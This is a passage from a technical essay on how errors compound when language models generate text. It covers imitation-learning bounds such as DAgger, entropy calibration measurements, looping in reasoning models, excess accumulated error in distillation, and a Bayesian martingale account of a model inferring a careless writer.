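T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula holds exactly for a model that has to write a long row of zeros by copying the previous digit, and that writes the other binary digit with probability ε. After a slip, the model copies ones, so every digit is wrong until another slip restores the zeros. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the model were given the correct previous digit each time. As the row gets longer, the fraction of wrong digits approaches one half.

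These examples prove that the quadratic rate can occur, but they only partly resemble ordinary writing. Ross and Bagnell's ε counts disagreements with the expert, and in prose most disagreements are harmless. The bound also allows for the maximum loss at every step after an error. A transformer may do much better, as the 2019 experiment with shuffled opening passages suggested. Some errors do behave like the copied digit, though. If a long calculation uses a wrong intermediate result, every later line can be wrong even when the arithmetic in it is correct.

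### Corrections on the learner's own path

Plain imitation is fragile because experts rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from it. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, collects the missing demonstrations. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the data, trains a new policy on the full dataset, and repeats.

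The guarantee uses two quantities. Let ε now be the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

The proof compares a series of mixed runs in which the learner controls the first steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later can raise the cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. The actions differ with probability ε on average, and each difference adds at most u to the expected cost. After T moves, the learner controls the whole run, and the expected cost has risen by at most uTε.

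If the expert can limit the damage from any mistake to five steps' worth of cost, u is 5, and a learner with ε = 0.001 adds at most 0.5 over 100 steps. If a mistake can spoil the whole run whatever the expert does, u can be as large as T. The bound is then 10, the same as the quadratic one, so the expert's corrections don't improve it. According to Ross and colleagues, u stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) relies on the same condition to show that its algorithm, Stagger, improves on plain imitation. Stagger has the expert label single states instead of whole runs.

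Besides a task that allows recovery from mistakes, DAgger needs an expert who can label whatever states the learner reaches. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The main theorem also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), a condition that large neural networks don't generally satisfy. The theorem guarantees only that one of the policies will do about as well on its own states as the best available policy does on the states collected during training. If no available policy does well on those collected states, ε is large and the cost grows steeply with T, though still linearly.

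On-policy distillation closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text differs because it rewards results and may not reveal the right next token. Whether u is small for text depends on what counts as a correct answer. An expert who takes over after the error "it reached Leeds at ten" can fix it with a few tokens if the reader accepts corrections, but otherwise the whole answer counts as wrong.

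### When length does not weaken the guarantee

Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes the learner's error rate as given and keeps it fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues proved a result in 2024 that starts from the amount of training data instead. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues restate, developers have M candidate models, one of which matches the true distribution of texts exactly. They choose the candidate with the lowest log loss on N training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

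D² ≤ 2 × ln(M/δ) / N

D is the Hellinger distance between the distribution of whole generated texts and that of real ones. D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible texts, where p and q are a text's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. If readers score the quality of each complete text between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the average for real texts.

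The formula gives the same bound for texts of any length. With a million candidates, 100,000 training texts and δ = 1 per cent, D² is at most 0.00037 and D at most 0.019, so the model's average score is within 0.019 of the real writers' average.

The result depends on a property of log loss. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the entire text. Minimising this sum selects the model that makes the complete training texts most probable, even though the model only predicts one token at a time. Longer training texts also contain more evidence. A small flaw that shows at every token is easier to detect over 10,000 tokens than over 100, so the flaws that survive training have to be smaller when texts are longer. This offsets the greater number of steps at which they can do harm. Rohatgi and colleagues add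 that other common losses, such as squared error, depend less favourably on length even when one candidate model is exactly right.

The theorem therefore shows that training on correct text need not make errors compound, but its assumptions are demanding. The training texts must be independent samples from the true distribution, and users' prompts must come from the same distribution as the openings of those texts. The set of candidates must not grow with the length of the text, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same parameters at every position. Training must also find the candidate with the lowest loss.

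The hardest requirements are that the set be small and still contain the truth. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* raises this objection for fine-tuning, where developers train a model on example answers. In a rough calculation, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 11 billion, and the bound brings D below 1 only with more than 22 billion training texts. Many of those settings produce almost identical models, so the count exaggerates how much data training needs, but the simplest form of the theorem still gives no useful guarantee for a network of that size.

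### When none of the available models is exactly right

Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens when the set of candidates doesn't contain the true distribution, a situation called misspecification. They think this may be the case for language models. A network of limited capacity has to represent all the text on the internet, and developers often train a small student on the output of a much stronger teacher. No trained model can then be perfect, so the fair comparison is with the best candidate in the set. They look for the smallest factor C for which

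D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best candidate) + sampling error

where the sampling error disappears as the amount of data grows. If C is a constant, length does no extra harm. They prove that log loss can have a C of order T, the length of the text. In the worst case C is infinite, because a candidate that gives zero probability to any text in the training data has an infinite loss and can't win, however good it is otherwise.

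Choosing between two imperfect models by log loss can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose model A matches human writing exactly, except for one text in a thousand that is in a language it can't handle. It begins such texts as often as people do but continues them badly, at an extra log loss of 2 bits per token. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, at an extra 0.001 bits per token. Averaged over all human text, A's extra loss is 0.002 bits per token, so B has the lower log loss. But 999 of every 1,000 texts by A are just like human ones, and A's D² never exceeds 0.002 at any length. B's small errors add up over a text. If they are independent, its D² is about 0.03 after 100 tokens and 0.32 after 1,000, roughly 17 and 160 times the limit for A.

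Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each token must have a C of at least order T in the worst case. This includes the objectives of online imitation algorithms such as DAgger, so DAgger's corrections don't always prevent errors from amplifying when the model is misspecified. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares distributions over whole texts, does achieve a constant C, so the training data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. But it requires solving a nested optimisation problem that is impractical for real models.

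They studied whether a cleverer method could be fast for autoregressive linear models, in which the features of the text are fixed and training sets only their weights. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep C nearly constant for these models. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can use more computation to reduce C to about T/K for any chosen constant K. With T = 1,000 and K = 10, C falls from about 1,000 to about 100, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

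Of the two assumptions about the candidates, misspecification fits language models better, because it is hard to believe that any setting of a network's parameters reproduces human writing exactly. Real models still may not suffer the full amplification, since the lower bound shows only that some combinations of candidates and target text cause it. The amplification also disappears if some candidate is close to the truth by a stricter measure, χ²-divergence, which can be very large when a model gives tiny probabilities to texts that people do write. Model A is not close to the truth by that measure, and nobody knows whether the best available settings of a large transformer are.

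Text can also be good when the distance is large, because D is only an upper limit on the loss of quality, and the actual loss can be much smaller.

### A limit on how far entropy can drift

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, derived a bound for a quantity that researchers can measure directly. If a model's predictions match the text it imitates, the entropy of its own text should equal its log loss on real text. Their theorem limits the gap between the two. In the simplified form that Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give, the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

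ε + √(εt)

This time ε is the average KL divergence per token between real text and the model. The divergence and the entropy are measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With ε = 0.001, the permitted gap is 0.10 nats at step 10, 0.32 at step 100, 1.0 at step 1,000 and 3.2 at step 10,000. Multiplying the length by 100 multiplies the gap by about 10, so even in this worst case the gap grows more slowly than the length.

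The simplified form leaves out a large factor. The original bound applies to the average entropy over T tokens, after mixing a tiny amount of uniform randomness into the model so that no text has a probability near zero. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

√(2ε(T+1)) × (ln V + ln(1/ε)/T)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows a gap of up to 4.9 nats. The entropy of one token can't exceed ln V, which is 10.8 nats, so at T = 1,000 the bound of 15.3 nats excludes nothing.

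Both formulas are upper bounds, so they can't be used to predict that a particular model will drift. A model whose entropy stays constant satisfies them just as well as one that collapses. Drift has to be measured, and Cao and colleagues did find rising entropy in models without instruction tuning.

Braverman and colleagues also show that no better general bound exists when ε is at least about 1/T. Their example is a model that writes exactly like people but has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words, like the learner that leaves the demonstrated path for good. If this chance applies at every step and T is 1,000, an average of 37 per cent of the words in the model's own text are random. The model's log loss on human text barely reflects this, because human text never makes the switch, and reserving a thousandth of the probability for switching adds only about 0.001 nats per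 token.

### Errors in generation and errors in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that many critics of next-token prediction confuse the growth of errors during generation with a failure in training. When errors snowball as a model reads its own output, the model may still predict each token accurately as long as the text before it is correct. A program that detects mistakes and makes the model back up could then recover a correct answer. If teacher forcing has instead produced a bad predictor, the model gives wrong answers even after correct text.

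Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, in which only one of several arms leads from the centre to the goal, isolates the training failure. They trained small and large transformers, and a different architecture called Mamba, on up to 200,000 graphs. When they supplied a randomly chosen first node on new graphs, nearly all the models followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The result was less clear only on graphs with many arms, where training was harder. They call the shortcut of following the current arm the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

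The shortcut also makes the correct method harder to learn. Once a model can predict all the later nodes from their neighbours, it needs to work out the route only for the first node. That requires tracing the arm back from the goal through several steps, and a mistake in any of them usually gives the wrong answer. Training therefore provides little signal when the model gets only some of the steps right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination of steps grows exponentially with the number of steps.

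Two experiments tested this explanation by changing the training. In the first, models had to write the route backwards from the goal. Each node then had only one possible predecessor, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The second experiment replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with meaningless placeholders, which removed the shortcut. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new examples. Both results suggest that the networks could represent the solution and that ordinary teacher forcing had kept them from learning it.

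In the recursion, nearly all the error here comes from b at the first choice, and g has little effect. With five arms, the models succeed about 20 per cent of the time regardless of arm length.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program wrapped around such a model can recover a plan from it. This is true in that the model has no plan to recover, but a program could still check each finished route, reject it if it is wrong, and have the model generate another. With five arms, this would take five attempts on average. If a task required ten such choices in a row and the program could check only the final result, it would take nearly 10 million.

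## Measured deterioration in long generated text

Researchers can test whether generated text deteriorates with length by comparing the model's entropy per step with its log loss on human text. The two should match at every length. If entropy keeps rising while log loss stays level, the model's own text is making its predictions more uncertain than human text would.

### Rising entropy in small and large models

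Cao and colleagues ran this test on 19 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The models came from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) and had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 texts from each of three collections: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. For each text, the model received 128 tokens of the human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and then generated up to 1,024 tokens.

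Log loss on the human texts stayed level or fell slightly with position. Entropy in the models' own texts rose with length, and the gap between entropy and log loss widened. Braverman and colleagues had already found this rise in earlier networks, so the new question was whether larger models avoid it.

Cao and colleagues measured miscalibration as the average entropy per step minus the average log loss, and fitted a power law to it:

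miscalibration ∝ (model size)^s

If the exponent s is 0, size makes no difference. Across all the families, s was about −0.05 for the two collections of prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have about 11 per cent less miscalibration on prose and 50 per cent less on code. The newer families did better than these averages.

| Collection and model families | Exponent s | Reduction from a tenfold larger model | Increase in size needed to halve miscalibration |
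|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | none | no increase is enough |
| Prose, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 26% | about 200 times |
| Code, Pythia and Llama 2 | about −0.2 | 37% | 32 times |
| Code, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.35 | 55% | about 7 times |

The largest Qwen2.5 model is 144 times the size of the smallest. With an exponent of −0.13, that increase in size removes a little under half of the miscalibration on prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers end training with cleaner, less varied text, but they could not check this because only Pythia's training details are public. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exponents may not hold for current models.

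### Rare tokens as a possible cause

Human writing contains many rare words and ideas. A model has to give each of them some probability, but it has seen too few examples to learn what normally follows them. Cao and colleagues propose that when a model samples one of these rare items, the unfamiliar text disrupts its later predictions.

They worked this out for a deliberately simple model that only counts tokens. It sees m training tokens, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. While it writes, there is a probability q at each step that it draws a token it saw exactly once in training. From then on its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C, because the rare token stays in the text. As long as qt is small, the average entropy at step t is

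H(t) ≈ H₀ + q × t × C

where H₀ is the normal entropy. With q = 0.0001 and C = 4 nats, the average rises by 0.04 nats by step 100 and by about 0.4 nats by step 1,000. No single text drifts gradually in this model. By step 1,000, about one text in ten has derailed completely and the rest are normal.

The rise is linear because the simple model never recovers, like the imitation learner that leaves the demonstrated path for good. It therefore can't help to settle whether real models recover. Its main use is to predict how quickly more training data should help. For large m, q is proportional to

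m^(1/α − 1)

so the benefit of more data depends on how common rare tokens are. For code, Cao and colleagues measured an α of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. Ten times as much data would cut the risk of derailing by 54 per cent. The stories had an α of 1.114, an exponent of −0.10 and a cut of only 21 per cent. For Wikipedia, α was 0.918 and the formula gives +0.09, a slight increase in risk, although the derivation strictly requires an α above 1.

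If developers increase data and model size together, these exponents should roughly match the measured ones, and they do put code well ahead of prose. But the comparison covers only three collections, and code differs from prose in other ways, such as its strict syntax. Cao and colleagues say the link needs to be tested on more datasets. They also did not test the mechanism directly, for example by inserting rare tokens into normal text and measuring entropy afterwards. Almost every token in a large model's vocabulary appears many times in its training data, so the explanation has to apply to rare ideas or combinations of words instead.

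### What entropy does not measure

Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by their entropy. The highest-entropy excerpts were incoherent. One, at 7.6 nats per token, consisted of fragments of web addresses and stray symbols. The lowest-entropy excerpts were repetitive or copied from the training data, including a long list of storm names at 0.55 nats and an article about an episode of *The Office* at 0.07. Excerpts in the middle, at about 2.5 nats, generally read well. MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, also fell when entropy was too high or too low.

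Text with normal entropy can still be inaccurate. One of the middle excerpts, about an Antarctic glacier, reported a warming of "1iq Celsius". The false sentence "It reached Leeds at ten" is as ordinary as the true one, so a model's entropy for the next word may be no higher after it. Measuring entropy therefore can't detect the errors that LeCun's argument is about unless they also make the text strange.

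Averages can hide failures too. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's texts have a normal entropy of 2.5 nats, 10 per cent have become repetitive, with entropy close to 0, and 10 per cent have become incoherent, with entropy of 5 nats. The average is still about 2.5 nats, so the model could appear perfectly calibrated even though a fifth of its texts are useless.

### How narrower sampling keeps text coherent

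Developers usually prevent incoherence by making improbable tokens even less likely. One method is to lower the temperature, τ. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values favour the most probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

Suppose that at some point in a text, human writers choose among three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, and a model has learned these exactly. The table shows how the model's probabilities change when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5.

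| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.80 | 0.947 |
| Probability of the second token | 0.19 | 0.053 |
| Probability of the third token | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| Entropy of the model's choice | 0.78 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Log loss on human text | 0.78 bits | 0.99 bits |

The model now draws the third token about once in 6,800 attempts instead of once in 100. This is a large gain if that token would have derailed the text. But people do use the token, and the model has become worse at predicting what they write.

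Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the third token in the example gets probability zero, which makes the log loss infinite on human text that contains it.

Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.8 to 1. Lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss, as in the example, and the temperature at which the two matched was similar for small and large models. This would explain why developers use similar settings for models of very different sizes.

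Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had a comparable effect. It generally lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. In Qwen2.5, larger models changed more, and the largest ended up with entropy below their log loss, so they had become too predictable. Llama 3 did not follow this pattern. Instruction tuning seemed to increase its miscalibration, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a misconfigured tokenizer.

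These results suggest why current assistants can write long, coherent texts although even large models drift. According to Cao and colleagues, tuning and cautious sampling keep assistants away from the unusual tokens that would make them drift, but also make their writing less varied. Scale alone would not have produced the same stability.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Log loss rises both when a model loses variety and when its style changes. An assistant that has learned to explain things plainly will assign a lower probability to a Reddit story even if its own answers are as varied as before. The study also stopped at 1,024 tokens and included no reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

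Cao and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a model can be calibrated without increasing its log loss. Their procedure lowers a token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Suppose a rare surname and a stray piece of web code each have a probability of 0.1 per cent. Lowering the temperature penalises both equally. The new procedure would penalise only the code if nonsense usually follows it and normal text usually follows the surname.

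The proof assumes that developers can train accurate predictors of this future entropy, with a separate predictor for every position and every possible token. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 51 million predictors, and developers would have to generate many sample texts to collect the data for each. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical but offer it as evidence that the loss of variety is avoidable.

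### Repetition and loops

Text can also deteriorate by becoming too predictable. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2020 by showing that decoding methods that favour probable text can produce bland, repetitive output. They also measured a form of error compounding in the strict sense, in which each repeat of a phrase raises the probability of another repeat, as did Xu and colleagues in 2022.

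If a model has a 50 per cent chance of leaving a loop after each repeat, the chance that it is still looping after ten repeats is about one in a thousand. But if feedback halves the chance of leaving each time, from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5 and so on, the model has a 29 per cent chance of never leaving.

Loops became less common as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but they have returned in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared in it at least 20 times.

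Every model looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped 76 per cent of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same way looped 37 per cent of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers, whereas QwQ-32B, the teacher whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. All the models except one of the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on harder problems. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13 per cent of its attempts at the 20 easiest.

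A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would not loop more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute loops to learning errors and describe two ways these errors could cause them.

The first occurs when the right next step is hard to learn and a harmless circular step, such as restating a known fact, is easy. Suppose that the teacher takes the right step 70 per cent of the time and restates a fact 30 per cent of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four other possible steps, the best it can do in training is to split the 70 per cent equally, giving each of the five 14 per cent. Restating the fact still has 30 per cent, so greedy decoding picks it every time the same choice arises.

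Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with small transformers on a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task in which the training examples sometimes returned to the start. At low temperature, the models kept returning to the start. Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping by making the models try different arms, but it didn't teach them which arm was right. In the standard version of the hard task, they still found the goal only about as often as they would by guessing.

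The second mechanism can occur without a hard step. If four steps are equally good, a student might assign them probabilities of 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent. The error is tiny, but greedy decoding always picks the step with the highest probability, and the student tends to make the same small error in similar situations. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

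In another example, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop on a problem about pairing letters into words. Pipis and colleagues gave its text, up to just before the final loop, to QwQ-32B, also with greedy decoding. The larger model did not loop and made substantial progress. The outcome in this case therefore depended on the model as well as on the flawed text, though a single example can't show how often a stronger model would recover.

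Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution thus reduces one kind of failure but risks another. In the earlier example with three tokens, suppose that the most probable token continues a loop each time. The chance of drawing it ten times in a row is 11 per cent at temperature 1 and 58 per cent at temperature 0.5. The lower setting makes strange tokens less likely but a loop much harder to leave. Truncation carries a similar risk if it removes the less probable tokens that would have ended the loop.

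This is why the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a fairly high temperature. Pipis and colleagues regard that as a stopgap. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students hardly looped, but their answers were still much longer than their teacher's, which suggests they were still wasting steps.

### Excess accumulated error

Entropy and loop counts don't measure how much of a model's error comes from using its own text as input. In 2022, Arora and colleagues proposed excess accumulated error, a measure that separates this error from the error the model would make even after perfect text. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the version now used in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher.

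Let R(l) be the student's total error over l tokens when it reads its own text. The error at each step is the KL divergence of the student's next-token distribution from the teacher's. Let ε(l) be the average error per step when the student reads text by the teacher instead. Then

excess accumulated error = (R(l) − l × ε(l)) / (l × ε(l))

If a student has an average error of 0.1 nats per token on the teacher's text, its expected total error over 200 tokens is 20 nats. If its total error on its own text is 26 nats, the excess is 30 per cent. An excess of zero means that the student accumulates no more error on its own text than on the teacher's.

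How the excess changes with length shows whether errors keep growing. If each step on the student's own text has 1.3 times the normal error, the excess is 30 per cent at any length. If instead the error per step starts at the normal level and rises by 0.1 per cent of that level with every token, the excess is about 5 per cent after 100 tokens and 50 per cent after 1,000. The total error then grows roughly with the square of the length, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

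Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, measured the excess in small models that answer questions about images. With both ordinary fine-tuning and standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then settled at around 30 per cent. Conditioning on their own text therefore harmed these models, but the harm per token stopped increasing after the initial rise. In the recursion for deviation, this looks more like a negative g, with deviation levelling off, than like exponential growth. The result covers one kind of task and only the lengths they measured.

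Their own training method kept the excess error between −10 and 10 per cent. At each position in a correct answer, the student draws four possible next tokens from its own distribution, and training brings its prediction after each one closer to the teacher's. Early in the text the excess was negative, meaning the student matched the teacher better on its own text than on reference text. Dhakal and colleagues trained small GPT-2 students to match their teacher's intermediate layers as well as its output, and also report less excess error than with standard distillation.

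A student can have a lower percentage excess than another and still be worse. If one student has a total error of 26 nats on its own text and 20 on the teacher's, its excess is 30 per cent. A second student with 30 and 25 nats has an excess of 20 per cent, but it is further from the teacher on both kinds of text.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, avoid this problem by measuring exposure bias as the student's error on its own text minus its error on the teacher's text, instead of as the ratio of the two. They compared students that learned only from the teacher's full distribution with students that also learned from single tokens drawn from it. The added tokens increased the students' error on the teacher's text but reduced exposure bias by more, so the error on the students' own text fell.

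Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a wrong token does far more harm in some places than in others. Changing a plus to a minus in a calculation can ruin everything after it, whereas replacing "excellent" with "great" usually changes nothing important. They call the first kind of place a bridge and the second a garden. Formally, they imagine a writer that follows the teacher everywhere except at one point, where it must use a given token. The sensitivity of that point to that token is the resulting rise in the student's average error, divided by the probability that the teacher reaches that point. Bridges resemble Arbuzov and colleagues' key tokens, but Wang and colleagues define them by the damage that a wrong choice does later.

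These measures all use the teacher as the standard of correctness, even on flawed text that the teacher would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examined this with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student.

The teachers' predictions after student-written text differed from those after reference text, and the difference grew as the text got longer. The paper treats this as a sign that errors accumulate in the teachers' guidance too. But some of the growth would probably occur without any errors, because two correct solutions to the same problem can use different steps and so have different next words.

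The same paper found that students gave their own tokens a higher probability than the teachers did. This is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the average gap in log probability on the student's own tokens is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative. Even a student better than its teacher would show this gap.

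## What it means for a model to notice that its text is getting worse

Rising entropy shows that a model's predictions change as its own text accumulates, but it doesn't show what inside the model responds to that text. The claim that a model registers and reinforces deterioration means that it detects its text getting worse and then writes more text of the same poor quality. Words such as "detect" and "notice" can mean at least three things here, and evidence that a model does one of them is often weak evidence that it does the others.

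### Three senses of "notice"

The weakest sense of noticing is *dependence*, where the model's output merely changes when the text before it contains errors. The digit-copying model in Kääriäinen's example has this property, although nothing in it measures the quality of its text.

*Representation* is a stronger sense of noticing. When a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model represents quality if its activations encode an estimate of how good the text is, or how skilled its writer is, and that estimate affects what the model writes next.

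In the everyday sense of "notice", a writer who notices an error says so, as in "It reached Leeds at ten, no, eleven". A model can also write such a *statement*.

| Sense | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The model writes worse after a text with errors than after the same text without them | The errors may have removed information that the task needs |
| Representation | A simple classifier can read quality from the activations, and changing the activations in that direction changes the output | The classifier may have found something that goes along with quality, such as topic |
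| Statement | The model objects to flawed sentences more often than to sound ones | Phrases such as "wait" may be a habit of style |

Most of the sentences a model flags as flawed can be sound, so counting its flags is not enough. If 2 per cent of its sentences are flawed, and it flags 60 per cent of the flawed ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones, only about one flag in five marks a real error.

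A statement also need not lead to a repair, as OpenThinker3-1.5B showed when it started again after a contradiction and repeated its mistake.

None of the three requires awareness. A spam filter estimates the probability that a message is spam and acts on the estimate, but few people would call it aware. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "belief" in a similarly limited sense, to mean the confidence that a model's output expresses, and leaves open whether models hold beliefs as people do.

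### Inferring a careless writer

Representing the quality of a text helps a model predict what comes next, because earlier errors are evidence about who is writing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful writers make an error in 1 per cent of their sentences, careless writers make one in 10 per cent, and careless writers produce 5 per cent of the training texts. Before processing any of a text, an ideal predictor would give each sentence a 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per cent chance of containing an error.

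Now suppose that two of the first ten sentences contain errors. Each error is ten times as likely from a careless writer, and each clean sentence is 0.90/0.99 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the writer is careless are

(0.05 / 0.95) × 10² × (0.90 / 0.99)⁸ ≈ 2.46

which is a probability of about 71 per cent. The predicted error rate for the next sentence is 0.71 × 10 + 0.29 × 1, or about 7.4 per cent. Two errors have multiplied it by five.

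If the model wrote those ten sentences itself, the same calculation applies, because the text contains no sign of its source. The model would then keep writing like a careless author even if it could write like a careful one. Forty clean sentences would return the estimate to roughly its starting value, but a model that makes errors at a rate of 7.4 per cent will rarely write forty clean sentences in a row.

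### Why the inference alone does not make text worse on average

The example seems to lead to decline because it starts from an unlucky text. The table includes the other texts the same ideal predictor could have written, and shows how often it would write each kind if it sampled every sentence from its own predictions.

| Errors in the first ten sentences | Share of texts | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted error rate |
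|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 71% | 7.4% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 97% | 9.7% |

Most texts contain no errors, and in those the predicted error rate falls slightly. The large increases are rare. Averaged over all the texts, the predicted rate after ten sentences is still 1.45 per cent, and the probability of a careless writer still 5 per cent.

This is an instance of the *martingale property*. A quantity has this property if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. An ideal predictor's belief about a fixed fact, such as which kind of writer it is imitating, must have the property when the text comes from its own predictions. If the belief could be expected to rise, it should already be higher.

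The Pólya urn shows the same behaviour with coloured balls. As *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis* (2025) describes it, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. Suppose that the urn starts with one green ball and one blue. After the first draw the share of green is 2/3 or 1/3, each with probability 1/2, so on average it is still 1/2. In general, with g green balls among n, the expected share after the next draw is

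(g/n) × (g+1)/(n+1) + (1 − g/n) × g/(n+1) = g/n

Every green draw makes the next one more likely, yet the average never moves.

Single runs behave very differently from the average. After 100 draws from this urn, every number of green draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about one run in five has more than 80 green draws. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of urn models and their uses, the sequence of colours has the same probabilities as if someone had picked a hidden chance of green at random before the first draw and kept it fixed. With the two kinds of writer, the split is sharper, and in the long run 5 per cent of the texts settle into careless writing and 95 per cent into careful writing. The careless texts really do get worse, with the error rate rising from 1.45 to 10 per cent, but the predictor writes such texts exactly as often as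 people do.

### When a model errs more often than the writers it imitates

The average text gets worse only if the model's actual error rate differs from the one it predicts. For example, a model may have learned that careful people make errors in 1 per cent of sentences, but make extra errors of its own when it imitates a careful person. It then treats those extra errors as evidence that the writer is careless.

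In the illustration, one error multiplies the odds of a careless writer by ten, and about 24 clean sentences are needed to cancel it. The two effects therefore balance at an error rate of about 4 per cent, or one sentence in 25. If a model errs more often than this in its careful mode, its own errors will, on average, push it towards the careless mode, and every text will eventually become careless. At 6 per cent, a careless writer would become the more likely explanation after about 45 sentences.

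Below 4 per cent, careful writing is stable, but extra slips still make more texts careless. At 2 per cent, for example, early runs of slips are more common than the model predicts, so more than 5 per cent of texts end up careless while the rest stay careful. If cautious sampling makes the model err less often than it predicts, fewer than 5 per cent end up careless.

The 4 per cent threshold depends on the invented error rates. If careless writers made errors in only 3 per cent of sentences, the threshold would be about 1.8 per cent. It always lies between the error rates of the two kinds of writer, so if a model distinguishes finer grades of quality, its text can start getting worse after a smaller excess of errors.

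### The example of green objects

A model that registers an excess in its own text does not necessarily reinforce it. Samin illustrates this with a model that mentions green objects slightly more often than human writers do. The bias comes from the model's imperfect representation of its training text, not from the text itself. Once its own text contains an unusual amount of green, the model might mention green less, because people tend to vary their colours. It might instead infer that this particular writer is fond of green and mention it still more often, until everything in the text is green.

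Franchini's review gives a way to work out both outcomes. In the urns it covers, the chance that the next ball is green can be any function of the current share of green. The share tends to rise where this chance is higher than the share and to fall where it is lower. If the chance is a + b × share, with b below 1, the share settles at

a / (1 − b)

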